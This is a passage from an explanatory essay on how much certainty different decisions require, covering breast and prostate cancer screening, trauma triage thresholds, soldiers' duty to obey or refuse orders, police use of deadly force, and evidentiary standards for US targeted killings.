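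Real programmes show the same pattern. *Examining breast cancer screening recommendations in Canada* projects that, if current practice continues, radiologists will call back 7,849 women without cancer and find 432 cancers for every 100,000 mammograms (X-ray scans of the breast) between 2024 and 2043. About one recall in nineteen will find a cancer, as will about a third of the 1,350 biopsies. In the United States, according to *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, about three-quarters of breast biopsies find nothing harmful, and little is known about what level of risk should lead a radiologist to recommend one.

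Countries also accept different numbers of false alarms. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* reports that recall rates vary widely and are traditionally very low in the Netherlands. A 2005 Dutch simulation found that calling back more women would have caught a significant number of extra cancers with a limited increase in false alarms.

Most programs that help radiologists find cancer are designed to have roughly equal rates of false positives and false negatives, according to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*. Equal rates can still produce very unequal numbers of errors, because few of the women screened have cancer. If both rates were 10 per cent and five women in a thousand had cancer, a program would miss 50 cancers in 100,000 scans and raise 9,950 false alarms, about 200 for each missed cancer. Whether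 that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the rates don't measure.

### Deaths averted and cancers that would never have mattered

Predictive value also doesn't account for the harm of *overdiagnosis*, which means finding a real disease that would never have caused the patient any trouble, because it grows too slowly or because she would have died of something else first. The finding counts as a correct alarm, but she may have surgery or radiation that she didn't need.

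Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed. Researchers can only estimate how many are by comparing screened and unscreened people. In trials of mammography, between 11 and 19 per cent of the cancers found were overdiagnosed. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (2026) reports from a large British trial that the risk for prostate cancer rises steeply with age, because older men are more likely to die of something else before the cancer would have hurt them.

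The table below compares screening for breast and prostate cancer. The breast figures come from the *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel independent of the government. Six research teams estimated them using computer models of women who have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The prostate figures come from trials that Jennifer Pillay and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, as reported in McCrear's *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (2026). In those trials, researchers invited men for repeated PSA tests starting between ages 55 and 69 and followed them for about 20 years.

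| Per 1,000 people | Breast | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the cancer averted | 8.2 | about 2 |
| False alarms | 1,376 | about 150 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 14 (models range from 4 to 37) | about 20 |
| False alarms per death averted | about 170 | about 75 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers per death averted | about 1.7 | about 10 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the models assume that every woman attends screening for decades, while some of the invited men were never tested. There are more false alarms than women because each woman has up to eighteen mammograms. A woman screened every two years for ten years has a 38 per cent chance of at least one false alarm and a 6.7 per cent chance of a needless biopsy.

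Supporting the breast programme means judging that one death is worse than 170 false alarms and one or two overdiagnosed cancers. Many people would agree. The prostate programme is a harder choice, because it gives ten men an unnecessary cancer diagnosis for each death it averts, and treatment can leave them with leaking urine, bowel problems or difficulty with erections.

### Why the advice keeps changing

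Health bodies have revised their advice as researchers measured these harms, and have sometimes reversed the changes. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force stopped recommending regular mammograms from the age of 40 and instead recommended one every two years from 50, to reduce false alarms and needless biopsies. In 2016 it left women in their forties to decide with their doctors. In 2024 it moved the recommended starting age back to 40.

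Breast cancer among women in their forties had been rising by 2 per cent a year, and a higher base rate makes screening more worthwhile even if false alarms are weighed as heavily as before. The USPSTF's models estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 averts 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women and adds about 60 per cent more false alarms. That is roughly 400 extra false alarms for each extra death averted, more than twice the average for the whole programme. Some commenters on the draft thought the USPSTF was playing down the harms, but it did keep the two-year interval, because yearly scans would cause about 50 per cent more false alarms and overdiagnosed cancers.

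Basing screening schedules on each woman's risk could reduce the harm without giving up the benefit. *Five-Year Absolute Risk–Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening in the US* (2026) modelled several such schedules. In one, low-risk women have no scans and higher-risk women have one every year. Compared with scanning everyone every two years, it averts slightly more deaths (7.2 per 1,000 women against 6.8) with 8 per cent fewer false alarms.

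Advice on prostate cancer has changed even more. Widespread PSA testing led doctors to treat many slow-growing tumours and to order follow-up tests for men who had no cancer. In 2008 the USPSTF advised against testing men of 75 and over, and it later advised against testing men of any age. The rate of new diagnoses fell by almost 40 per cent between 2007 and 2014, according to *Prostate Cancer Statistics* (2026), a page on a urologist's website. The number of new cases then rose by 3 per cent a year from 2014 to 2022, with the fastest rise in advanced cancers, according to the American Cancer Society's *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026).

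The benefits of screening grew as the trials went on. In the largest European trial, doctors had to treat 48 men to prevent one death after 9 years of follow-up, 26 after 13 years and 18 after 16 years, according to *New biomarkers and multiplex tests for diagnosis of aggressive prostate cancer*. *The performance of prostate‐specific antigen density in long‐term prostate cancer‐mortality risk prediction* (2026) reports that the number of men they had to screen to prevent one death fell from 628 after 16 years to 456 after 23. False alarms and side effects happen early, but a slow cancer caught in time might not have killed the man for another twenty years. Anyone who weighed the two errors after ten years would therefore have counted most of the harm and only part of the benefit.

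Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2013 that PSA screening did not significantly reduce deaths from prostate cancer. It reversed this conclusion in May 2026. *Is a blood test (PSA) an effective screening method for prostate cancer?* reports two fewer deaths and 36 more diagnoses per 1,000 men over 23 years. In November the American Cancer Society (2026) recommended regular tests, with one every two years from 50 to 69 for men at average risk, according to CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines*. Since 2010 the society had only advised them to discuss testing with their doctors. It also wants doctors to reduce the harm that follows a high result, which is another way to make a low threshold acceptable.

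Britain decided differently in the same year. In November 2025, its screening committee had declined to endorse screening for all men, according to *Cochrane u-turn finds prostate cancer screening has benefit* (Chipman, 2026). The committee gave its final advice a week after that article. According to a patient group's blog post, *UK Narrows Prostate Cancer Screening to "A Few Thousand" Men* (IPCSG, 2026), it would offer tests only to men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the gene BRCA2 and a family history of certain cancers.

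These bodies had much the same evidence about deaths, so much of their disagreement is probably about how much two deaths in a thousand matter. Cochrane concedes that its conclusion depends heavily on the smallest benefit one regards as important. Roland Grad, a family doctor who worked on Pillay's review, thinks doctors should leave people without symptoms alone until there is good evidence for intervening. Researchers can count the false alarms but know much less about how bad they were. McCrear notes that of the eleven trials that compared inviting men to PSA screening with not inviting them, one reported on quality of life and none on the harms of treatment or on psychological effects.

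### Emergency triage

Ambulance crews and hospitals make a similar choice within minutes when they decide whether an injured person needs a full trauma team. *Under-triage* means that a badly injured patient does not get one, which is wrongful inaction. *Over-triage* means that the team is called for someone with minor injuries. The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5 per cent, and in 2014 it lowered its limit for over-triage from 30–50 per cent to 25–35 per cent, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. The Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10 per cent under-triage.

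The figures of 5 and 35 per cent are rates of error, not a harm ratio of seven to one, but they show which error the surgeons fear more. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* (2025), a German study, gives one reason. It cites research in which 30 per cent of patients died if they met the criteria for a trauma team but did not get the full treatment, against 21 per cent of those who got it. But the few under-triaged patients at the German hospital all survived, and the two groups in the earlier research may have differed in other ways.

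Hardly any trauma system meets the limits on both under-triage and over-triage, and *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* (2025) notes that no region-wide system does. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1 to 72 per cent and over-triage from 19 to 79 per cent. In Switzerland, 26 per cent of the patients at major trauma centres had first gone to a regional hospital, according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*.

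The trauma centre in *Simple modification*, also Swiss, shows how the limits conflict. It had 20 per cent under-triage and 76 per cent over-triage. If staff had followed their criteria exactly, under-triage would have been 4.6 per cent, within the American limit, but over-triage would have been about 87 per cent.

Some criteria find badly injured patients with far fewer needless calls than others. The centre called the team for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident alone. Dropping that rule would have avoided 257 needless calls and missed eight badly injured patients, or 32 calls avoided for each patient missed. Calling the team only for patients who were more deeply unconscious would have avoided 28 needless calls and missed nine patients, or about three calls for each. A hospital that considers a missed patient ten times as bad as a needless call should drop the accident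 rule and keep the consciousness rule as it is. *Simple modification* does not give a harm ratio, but any ratio between about three and 32 leads to the same decision, so the hospital does not need an exact one.

### Why patients can accept so many false alarms

A false alarm in screening normally leads to another test before anyone treats the patient. Suppose the 5,085 people with alarms in the invented example take a second test that is just as accurate but works differently, so its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 81 of the 90 ill people and about 250 of the 4,995 healthy ones. The predictive value would rise from under 2 per cent to 24 per cent, but the second test would miss nine more ill people. Repeating the first test might achieve little. An enlarged prostate, for example, can raise a man's PSA level every time, so the second result would be wrong for the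 same reason as the first.

Doctors can start with a low threshold because a positive result commits them to little, then require more certainty before each harsher step. Similarly, police need less certainty to stop someone briefly than a court needs to convict. Screening requires even less certainty than a police stop, since the women whom Canadian radiologists call back have only about a 5 per cent chance of having cancer.

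Patients also bear both errors themselves. A woman risks a missed cancer if she skips her mammogram and a needless biopsy if she goes, so she can weigh the two by her own values. In a criminal court, the defendant suffers from a wrongful conviction, but a wrongful acquittal may hurt a stranger. Screening can also help some people and harm others, since the two men in a thousand whom PSA tests save are not the twenty whom doctors overdiagnose. But no man knows in advance which group he might belong to, so each can decide whether the possible benefit is worth the risk to him.

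To choose which screening errors he will accept, a man needs to know the odds and be free to refuse. Juan Franco, first author of the 2026 Cochrane review, says in Cochrane's announcement of the findings that the review is not a blanket endorsement of screening, and that each man should decide with his doctor after hearing about the benefits and the risk of unnecessary treatment. An unconscious crash victim cannot make that choice, and a trauma team called out for a driver with only bruises may be unavailable to someone else. Surgeons therefore have to choose the acceptable errors in triage on everyone's behalf.

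## Soldiers' orders: presumed lawful unless plainly illegal

Surgeons who write triage rules would rather call out a trauma team unnecessarily than leave a badly injured patient without one. Military law also leans towards acting, even though a soldier's act may kill someone. A soldier who doubts that an order is legal must usually carry it out anyway, and if it turns out to be illegal, the law will usually excuse her. Her doubt does not protect the person she is ordered to shoot in the way that doubt protects the defendant in a criminal trial.

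### Disobeying at one's peril

Under the U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, which the president issues to govern military trials, an order to carry out a military task "may be inferred to be lawful, and it is disobeyed at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not apply to "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the ...". The 2024 edition is the latest listed on the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Current Publications* page, and The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who advise troops, reprints the relevant parts.

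A soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer can be sentenced to five years in prison in peacetime and to death in war. A soldier who thinks an order is illegal has to refuse first and find out later whether she was right, because the military judge decides the question at her trial. In *United States v. New* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, 2001), a soldier had refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. The judge at his trial ruled the order lawful but declined to decide whether the president could constitutionally send the troops, because he considered that a political question. The soldier received a bad-conduct discharge, and no court ever ruled on his main objection.

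It can be hard to predict whether a judge will find an order lawful, even when little is at stake. One military court upheld an order "not to write any more checks", while another rejected an order "not to write any checks" as much too broad. Under the Manual, conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

### The black flag

Israeli law has a close equivalent of the exception for patently illegal orders. In October 1956, as Israel prepared to invade the Sinai, the army declared a curfew for Arab villages inside Israel. Half an hour later, soldiers shot and killed 49 people from Kafr Qasim, including women and children, who were coming home from their fields unaware of the curfew (Al-Monitor, 2016). According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sealed Court Transcripts of Kafr Qasim Massacre Trial Revealed after 66 Years*, the transcripts contain the order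 to shoot curfew violators instead of arresting them.

The soldiers argued that they had obeyed orders. Judge Benjamin Halevy, who led the court, held that no one may obey a plainly illegal order. The illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order"; a technical or obscure breach of the law is not enough. He described an illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", as quoted in Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*. The trial of 1957–58 established the *manifestly unlawful order* in Israeli military law, according to *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013). An order is manifestly unlawful if any ordinary soldier should recognise it as illegal.

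American courts use a similar test. The Manual for Courts-Martial lets soldiers plead that they were following orders, unless they knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, though he said he had been told to kill everyone there. In 1973 an appeals court upheld his conviction, because anyone should have realised that such an order was illegal.

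Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, also allows a narrow excuse. Someone who commits a crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse matters mostly for war crimes.

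The manifest illegality test works for a massacre, because the soldier can see what is wrong. It helps a pilot much less when the target is a command post under a block of flats. The strike's legality depends on how many civilians the attackers expect to kill and how much the command post matters, and the pilot may know neither. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual allows for this. It requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors, but limits the duty where a subordinate is not competent to judge. It also says subordinates need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality". Some people have nevertheless proposed that machines use the same test, although a machine that screened every order would be doing more than the manual requires of soldiers.

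### Between the two rules

A soldier must obey some orders and refuse others, but in a wide range of cases between these, she suspects that an order is illegal and cannot be sure. The table shows her position at different levels of confidence. The percentages are only examples, because the law does not specify any.

| Soldier's confidence that the order is illegal | If she obeys and it was illegal | If she refuses and it was lawful |
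|---|---|---|
| 2%, a passing doubt | The law excuses her | A court can punish her |
| 50%, it could go either way | The law excuses her | A court can punish her |
| 90%, a strong suspicion, but sensible people might disagree | The law usually excuses her | A court can punish her |
| She knows it is illegal, or anyone would | A court can punish her for the crime | This hardly ever happens |

In the first three rows, obeying is legally safe or nearly safe, and refusing is risky. A soldier who is 90 per cent sure that an order is unlawful still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and so of being convicted, if she refuses. If she cares only about her own legal position, she should obey until the illegality is so obvious that a court would expect her to have seen it. She also has to guess what a court would expect her to see.

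An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the American military code makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order but has no matching crime of obeying an unlawful one. A soldier who obeys an order to murder someone faces a charge of murder, and whether she knew the order was unlawful matters only to her defence.

Kaplan's formula can express this as a harm ratio. If *C* is the harm of wrongly obeying and *R* the harm of wrongly refusing, refusing causes less expected harm when the probability that the order is unlawful is above *R* / (*R* + *C*).

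If, following Blackstone, we treat wrongly obeying as ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, a soldier should refuse any order that has more than a 9 per cent chance of being illegal. American military courts require far more certainty before a soldier has a duty to disobey. In *United States v. Huet-Vaughn* (1995), a desertion case, the court confined that duty to acts so clearly criminal "as to admit of no rational doubt of their unlawfulness". If we set this level of certainty at 90 per cent, the average figure that judges gave for proof beyond reasonable doubt, wrongly refusing counts as nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, which is nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio.

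That figure does not show that American judges think a missed strike is worse than a massacre. The Manual distinguishes an act under a lawful order, which is justified, from an act under an unlawful order, which is at best excused. An excused soldier did wrong but does not deserve blame, and the officer who gave the order may still have to answer for it. The legal threshold therefore determines whom to punish but leaves open what the soldier ought to do.

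The law has not always excused subordinates who obeyed unlawful orders. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the US Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on the president's orders, because Congress had implicitly forbidden such seizures. Under that rule, damages could ruin a subordinate even if the order had looked reasonable.

### Why armies prefer obedience

One reason to presume that orders are lawful is that nearly all of them are. Suppose that one order in a thousand is unlawful, and that soldiers suspect 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 5 per cent of lawful ones. As in the invented screening test, which has the same figures, fewer than 2 per cent of suspicions would be correct. The table compares three rules for 100,000 orders, counting ten units of harm for each unlawful order that soldiers carry out and one for each lawful order they refuse. The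 figures for the last rule assume that half of the unlawful orders are plainly illegal and that soldiers mistake one lawful order in 10,000 for a plainly illegal one.

| Rule | Unlawful orders refused (of 100) | Lawful orders refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse whenever suspicious | 90 | 4,995 | 5,095 |
| Refuse only what is plainly illegal | 50 | about 10 | about 510 |

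So someone who agrees with Blackstone that the wrongful act is ten times as bad could still support the manifest illegality test. Refusing on suspicion would be better than obeying every order only if wrongly obeying were more than about 55 times as bad as wrongly refusing. But the argument defends obedience only when the soldier's suspicion is weak evidence. It does not justify punishing a soldier for refusing an order she had good reason to think was probably illegal, since by the same weights she was right to refuse. The one-in-a-thousand rate also varies with the kind of order. An order to fix a truck is hardly ever criminal, while an order to shoot people on their way home is criminal more often than not.

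A related reason for the presumption is that superiors usually know more. A gunner cannot see the intelligence behind a target, so a lawful strike may look to her like an attack on an ordinary house. But subordinates sometimes know more. At Kafr Qasim, the soldiers could see that the people in front of them were villagers returning from work, and the officers who had planned the curfew could not.

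Armies also need speed. An article on Calley in War on the Rocks, a defence website, likened drawing fine legal distinctions in combat to steering "between Scylla and Charybdis", since a soldier risks a court-martial whichever way she errs. This is a good reason to excuse mistakes made under fire, but it would apply equally to a soldier who wrongly refused an order under fire, and the Manual does not excuse her. Many orders also leave time to ask questions. The Manual requires immediate compliance unless an order allows delay, but a soldier who says she intends to disobey an order due later has not yet disobeyed it.

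The most general reason is discipline. If troops obey only the orders they agree with, commanders cannot plan, and elected governments cannot rely on the army. A refusal can also rest on a delusion, as when Terry Lakin, a military doctor, refused to deploy because he doubted that Barack Obama had been born in the United States. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, cites three scholars who warn that officers are increasingly willing to pick and choose among lawful orders, and himself warns that "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity". He thinks a force that will do anything it is told is just as dangerous. Discipline explains why an army must be able to punish refusal, but it gives little guidance on how severely to punish a soldier who had a serious reason and harmed nobody.

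### Major Pfaff's software

Germany, where obedience to criminal orders had led to catastrophe, wrote a different rule. Under section 11 of its Soldiers Act, ignoring an order that violates human dignity is not disobedience, and a soldier must not obey an order that would make him commit a crime. A soldier who ignores an order because he wrongly believes it is such an order may also escape responsibility, if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably be expected to challenge the order through legal channels first. German law therefore excuses some soldiers in the right-hand column of the scale above whom an American court could punish. The dignity rule would matter most to a pilot ordered to shoot down a hijacked airliner.

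The best-known German refusal concerned software rather than a weapon. Florian Pfaff, a major, was working on a software project for the armed forces when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. He refused to continue because he feared the software would help the war, which he considered illegal. *HU macht Radio*, from the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights group that supported him, recounts that his superiors had him examined by psychiatrists for a week. The doctors found nothing wrong. His superiors then ordered him to stop considering whether he was taking part in a crime. In April he twice refused orders on grounds of conscience, according to Narr's pamphlet *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* ("On the duty of peace", 2006).

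The army tried to dismiss Pfaff and failed. Baudisch (2017) reports in *Germany v. N* that the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him of disobedience on 21 June 2005. Hebeler's legal commentary on the conflict between obedience and conscience, *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, calls this the first decision to accept that an order may not bind a soldier if carrying it out would violate his freedom of conscience. The decision goes further than the rule on human dignity, since nobody's dignity was obviously at stake in a software project. Pfaff also did not have to prove that the war was illegal, only that his conscience seriously forbade him to contribute.

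The defence ministry was worried enough to write guidance for its legal advisers. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), the aim was to limit the effect of such decisions on the army's readiness as far as possible while still respecting conscience. Not every objector has won in the German courts. In March 2025 the same court upheld the removal from service of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to have a Covid vaccination (*Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis*, 2025).

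Pfaff's case shows that an army can tolerate a refusal when someone else can do the work and nobody dies in the meantime. It is weaker evidence about combat, where a soldier's comrades may die if she refuses to give covering fire.

### What American troops say they would do

The dispute over refusing orders became political in the United States in November 2025. President Trump's administration was attacking boats in the Caribbean that it accused of smuggling drugs, and many observers thought the strikes were illegal. *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso) describes a video of 18 November in which six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, told troops "You can refuse illegal orders" and "You must refuse illegal orders". VoteVets (2026), a veterans' group that sides with the six, later wrote that Trump had tried to prosecute them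 but that the law was on their side.

The video's advice is legally correct for the bottom row of the scale. A soldier whose order falls in a higher row cannot use it, because she does not know whether the order is illegal. The boat strikes posed this problem, since government officials defended them as lawful and a sailor had no way to settle the argument.

The Human Security Lab, a research group that Charli Carpenter directs at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled 818 active-duty service members and released the results in August 2025. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80 per cent understood that they have a duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Fewer, just over 40 per cent, named particular orders they would feel compelled to disobey, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). The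 most common answer, from 26 per cent, was harming civilians, and another 15 per cent gave other examples, including torturing prisoners.

"Harming civilians" describes Kafr Qasim well, but it also covers many strikes that the law of war allows, because an attack on a military target can be lawful even if the attackers expect it to kill some civilians. A soldier who took the phrase literally would refuse many lawful orders. The poll also measured what troops believe, not what they do under pressure from an officer. Carpenter calls whether they would disobey "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

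The evidence for 2026 is more indirect. In August, during the war with Iran, Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026) reported that two organisations were seeing their sharpest rise in decades in troops seeking a discharge. Both organisations support conscientious objectors, and the rise could come from fear or opposition to the war as well as from doubts about particular orders. Applying for a discharge is also a way to avoid the risk of refusing an order.

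Troops can object to an order without refusing it. They can file a formal complaint against a commander, or write to an inspector general or a member of Congress, with legal protection against reprisals. Shulkitas wants to make objecting a duty for officers who think that a lawful order threatens the constitution. An officer would put the concern in writing to the commander and copy it to an inspector general, but the commander would still decide whether to proceed. Shulkitas argues that one officer often sees only a fragment of a larger pattern, and that written records let someone with a wider view piece the fragments together. Little is lost if the officer is wrong, but the order can still go ahead in the meantime, and the record cannot protect the people killed as a result.

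## How sure someone must be before killing without a trial

A soldier deciding whether to refuse an order to use force is judging someone else's decision. Whoever made that decision also worked from incomplete evidence, and in several settings the law lets them kill a person on less proof than a court would need to imprison that person.

### A burglar at a fence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose from a call about a prowler in Memphis on the night of 3 October 1974. Officer Elton Hymon went behind the house and saw someone run across the yard to a six-foot fence. He saw no weapon by the light of his torch and was "reasonably sure" the suspect was unarmed. When the suspect started to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head because he thought the suspect would otherwise get away. The suspect, Edward Garner, was fifteen and had taken a purse and ten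 dollars.

Tennessee let police use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled. This was the old English rule for felonies, which the Court quoted from Hale and cited Blackstone for. Hale and Blackstone wanted courts to be very careful with weak evidence, yet they accepted that an officer could kill a fleeing suspect on "just suspicion" if he could not catch him otherwise. Nearly all felonies then carried the death penalty, so shooting a guilty suspect brought forward a punishment he was likely to face anyway. By 1974 that reasoning no longer applied to burglary, and the maximum fine for running from the Memphis police was $50.

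The Court ruled six to three that police may not shoot an unarmed suspect who is not dangerous. "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape," Justice Byron White wrote. An officer may shoot a fleeing suspect only if there is no other way to prevent the escape and he has probable cause to believe the suspect poses a "significant threat" of death or serious injury to him or others. He must give a warning if he can.

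The Court narrowed the power to kill but left the required proof low. In the survey described earlier, trial judges put probable cause at about 50 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90. An officer may therefore shoot a man he has probable cause to think committed an armed robbery, on evidence too weak to convict him. By Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 50 per cent treats killing a harmless suspect as no worse than letting a dangerous one escape. The required probability that the suspect would harm someone may be lower still, because the officer needs probable cause only for a "significant threat", and a threat may never be carried out.

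The usual defence is that the officer is preventing harm, whereas a court punishes a past crime and can take months to decide. White assumed that police would probably not catch the suspect later, since nobody would otherwise argue for shooting him. These points explain why an officer may act before a trial, but not why 50 per cent is sure enough. In 1967 a presidential commission had proposed a stricter rule. An officer would have had to know "as a virtual certainty" that the suspect had committed an offence serious enough to justify deadly force, and in some cases also to believe that delaying the arrest created a substantial risk of death or serious injury. The officer would have needed near-proof of what the suspect had done, which someone may have seen, but could have relied on a forecast of what he would do. The Court mentioned this rule in a footnote and adopted the weaker standard.

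Tennessee's side objected that the Court's rule would force police to make split-second judgements about unknowable facts. White replied that officers already make such judgements, and that the old rule was no easier to apply, because an officer chasing a thief cannot know whether the stolen goods are worth enough to make the theft a felony. Most police departments had already given up shooting at non-violent suspects, and crime had not risen as a result. White also noted that only 3.8 per cent of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violence, so burglary alone is weak evidence that a suspect is dangerous.

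### Near certainty, as four administrations wrote it

In war, a state may kill enemy fighters without warning or any attempt at arrest. The main difficulty is knowing who is a fighter. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. This is hardest in *targeted killing*, which *Due Process and Targeted Killing of Terrorists* (Murphy and Radsan, 2010) defines as a state's premeditated killing, outside any court process, of a specific person it does not hold in custody. The United States has used drones for this in countries where it was not openly fighting a war, and successive presidents have written rules about how sure the attackers must be.

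Under President Obama, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". Except in "extraordinary circumstances", a strike on a named terrorist required near certainty that he was the lawful target, that he was at the place to be hit, and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. Officials had to consider capture first, and could not use a strike as punishment or as a substitute for a trial.

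President Trump's first administration replaced these rules. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed. The government blacked out how certain attackers had to be that the target was present, but Human Rights Watch (2017) cited reports that this standard had fallen to "reasonable certainty". The rules also let agencies propose exceptions in advance. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Common Dreams (2021), some of these lowered the standard for protecting civilian men to reasonable certainty too. Adult men are the civilians most likely to be mistaken for fighters, so these exceptions weakened protection for the group most at risk of that error.

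President Biden's version, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* of October 2022, required near certainty that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group and, again, that no non-combatant would be hurt. Exceptions needed the president's approval. Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back his 2017 rules, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes as the policy in force since then.

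| Rules | How sure about the target | How sure that no civilian will be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty that he is the right person and is there | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Officially secret, reportedly reasonable certainty that he is there | Near certainty, with reported exceptions for adult men |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty that he belongs to an approved group | Near certainty |
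| Trump, since 2025 | The 2017 rules again | The 2017 rules again |

No president published a percentage. Under Biden, it was still unclear what near certainty meant in practice, according to an analysis in Just Security, a website on national security law. According to the same analysis, a strike in Somalia under this standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. Even if near certainty meant 95 per cent for each judgement, the attackers would be right about both the target and the bystanders only about 90 per cent of the time, assuming the two judgements were independent.

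The 2017 change may also have mattered less than it seemed. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* distinguishes doubt about which fighter is in a house from doubt about whether the man in the house is a fighter at all. If everyone there is an enemy fighter, the law allows a strike even if the commander it was meant to kill has left. And an attacker cannot be nearly certain that no civilian will die unless he is nearly certain that the target is not a civilian. Read this way, the rule about civilians also sets the standard for identifying the target, and an exception to that rule lowers both standards.

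The procedure probably mattered as much as the wording. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to the group, and nothing could contradict them. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve, and a single objection stopped the strike. Requiring everyone to agree raises the standard, as it does for a jury, although these officials all worked from the same file. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official told CBS News that the faster process could weaken terrorist groups sooner but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

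### Enough evidence to kill but not to hold

The two standards of proof can be far apart, as shown by the boat strikes that led members of Congress to remind troops of their duty to refuse illegal orders. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025) describes a closed briefing on 30 October 2025, after the strikes had killed more than sixty people. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee who attended, said Pentagon officials told the committee that they did not need to identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a group that the administration had designated as terrorist, or to an affiliate.

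Three people were known to have survived. According to Jacobs, the officials said they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the burden of evidence. Some of those present wondered whether the government needed more evidence to detain a man than to kill him.

Some officials gave a less damning explanation, that the government had better evidence but would not expose informants or intercepted messages in court to convict minor smugglers. That may be true, but nobody outside the government has tested this evidence, and it concerns the boat more than each person on board. The administration says the strikes are lawful self-defence in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many lawyers deny that such a conflict exists. If they are right, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and killing them would be lawful only if they posed an imminent threat of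 violence.

### Beyond reasonable doubt, or no number at all

Two law professors, John Radsan, a former CIA lawyer, and Richard Murphy, argue that the CIA should be certain of its targets beyond reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials, and that someone independent should review its strikes. *The Evolution of Law and Policy for CIA Targeted Killing* (Radsan and Murphy, 2012) sums up their argument. The law of war generally requires only reasonable precautions. They think that is too little for a drone strike, which depends entirely on intelligence about one person. A drone crew can often watch for days, so a rule that requires all feasible care should require much more of them than of a soldier under fire.

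They also worry that greater accuracy could lead to more strikes. Drones should be more precise than bombs dropped from a piloted aircraft, and this makes it easier to use force, so governments use it sooner. More precise weapons could then cause a greater number of deadly mistakes, much as Epps thought a stricter standard of proof might lead to more wrongful convictions.

Even if targeting decisions used the criminal standard of proof, analysts would probably make more mistakes than juries at the same level of confidence. A jury becomes 90 per cent sure after a defence lawyer has attacked the evidence, whereas an analyst who feels that sure has usually heard only from colleagues who are looking for the same man.

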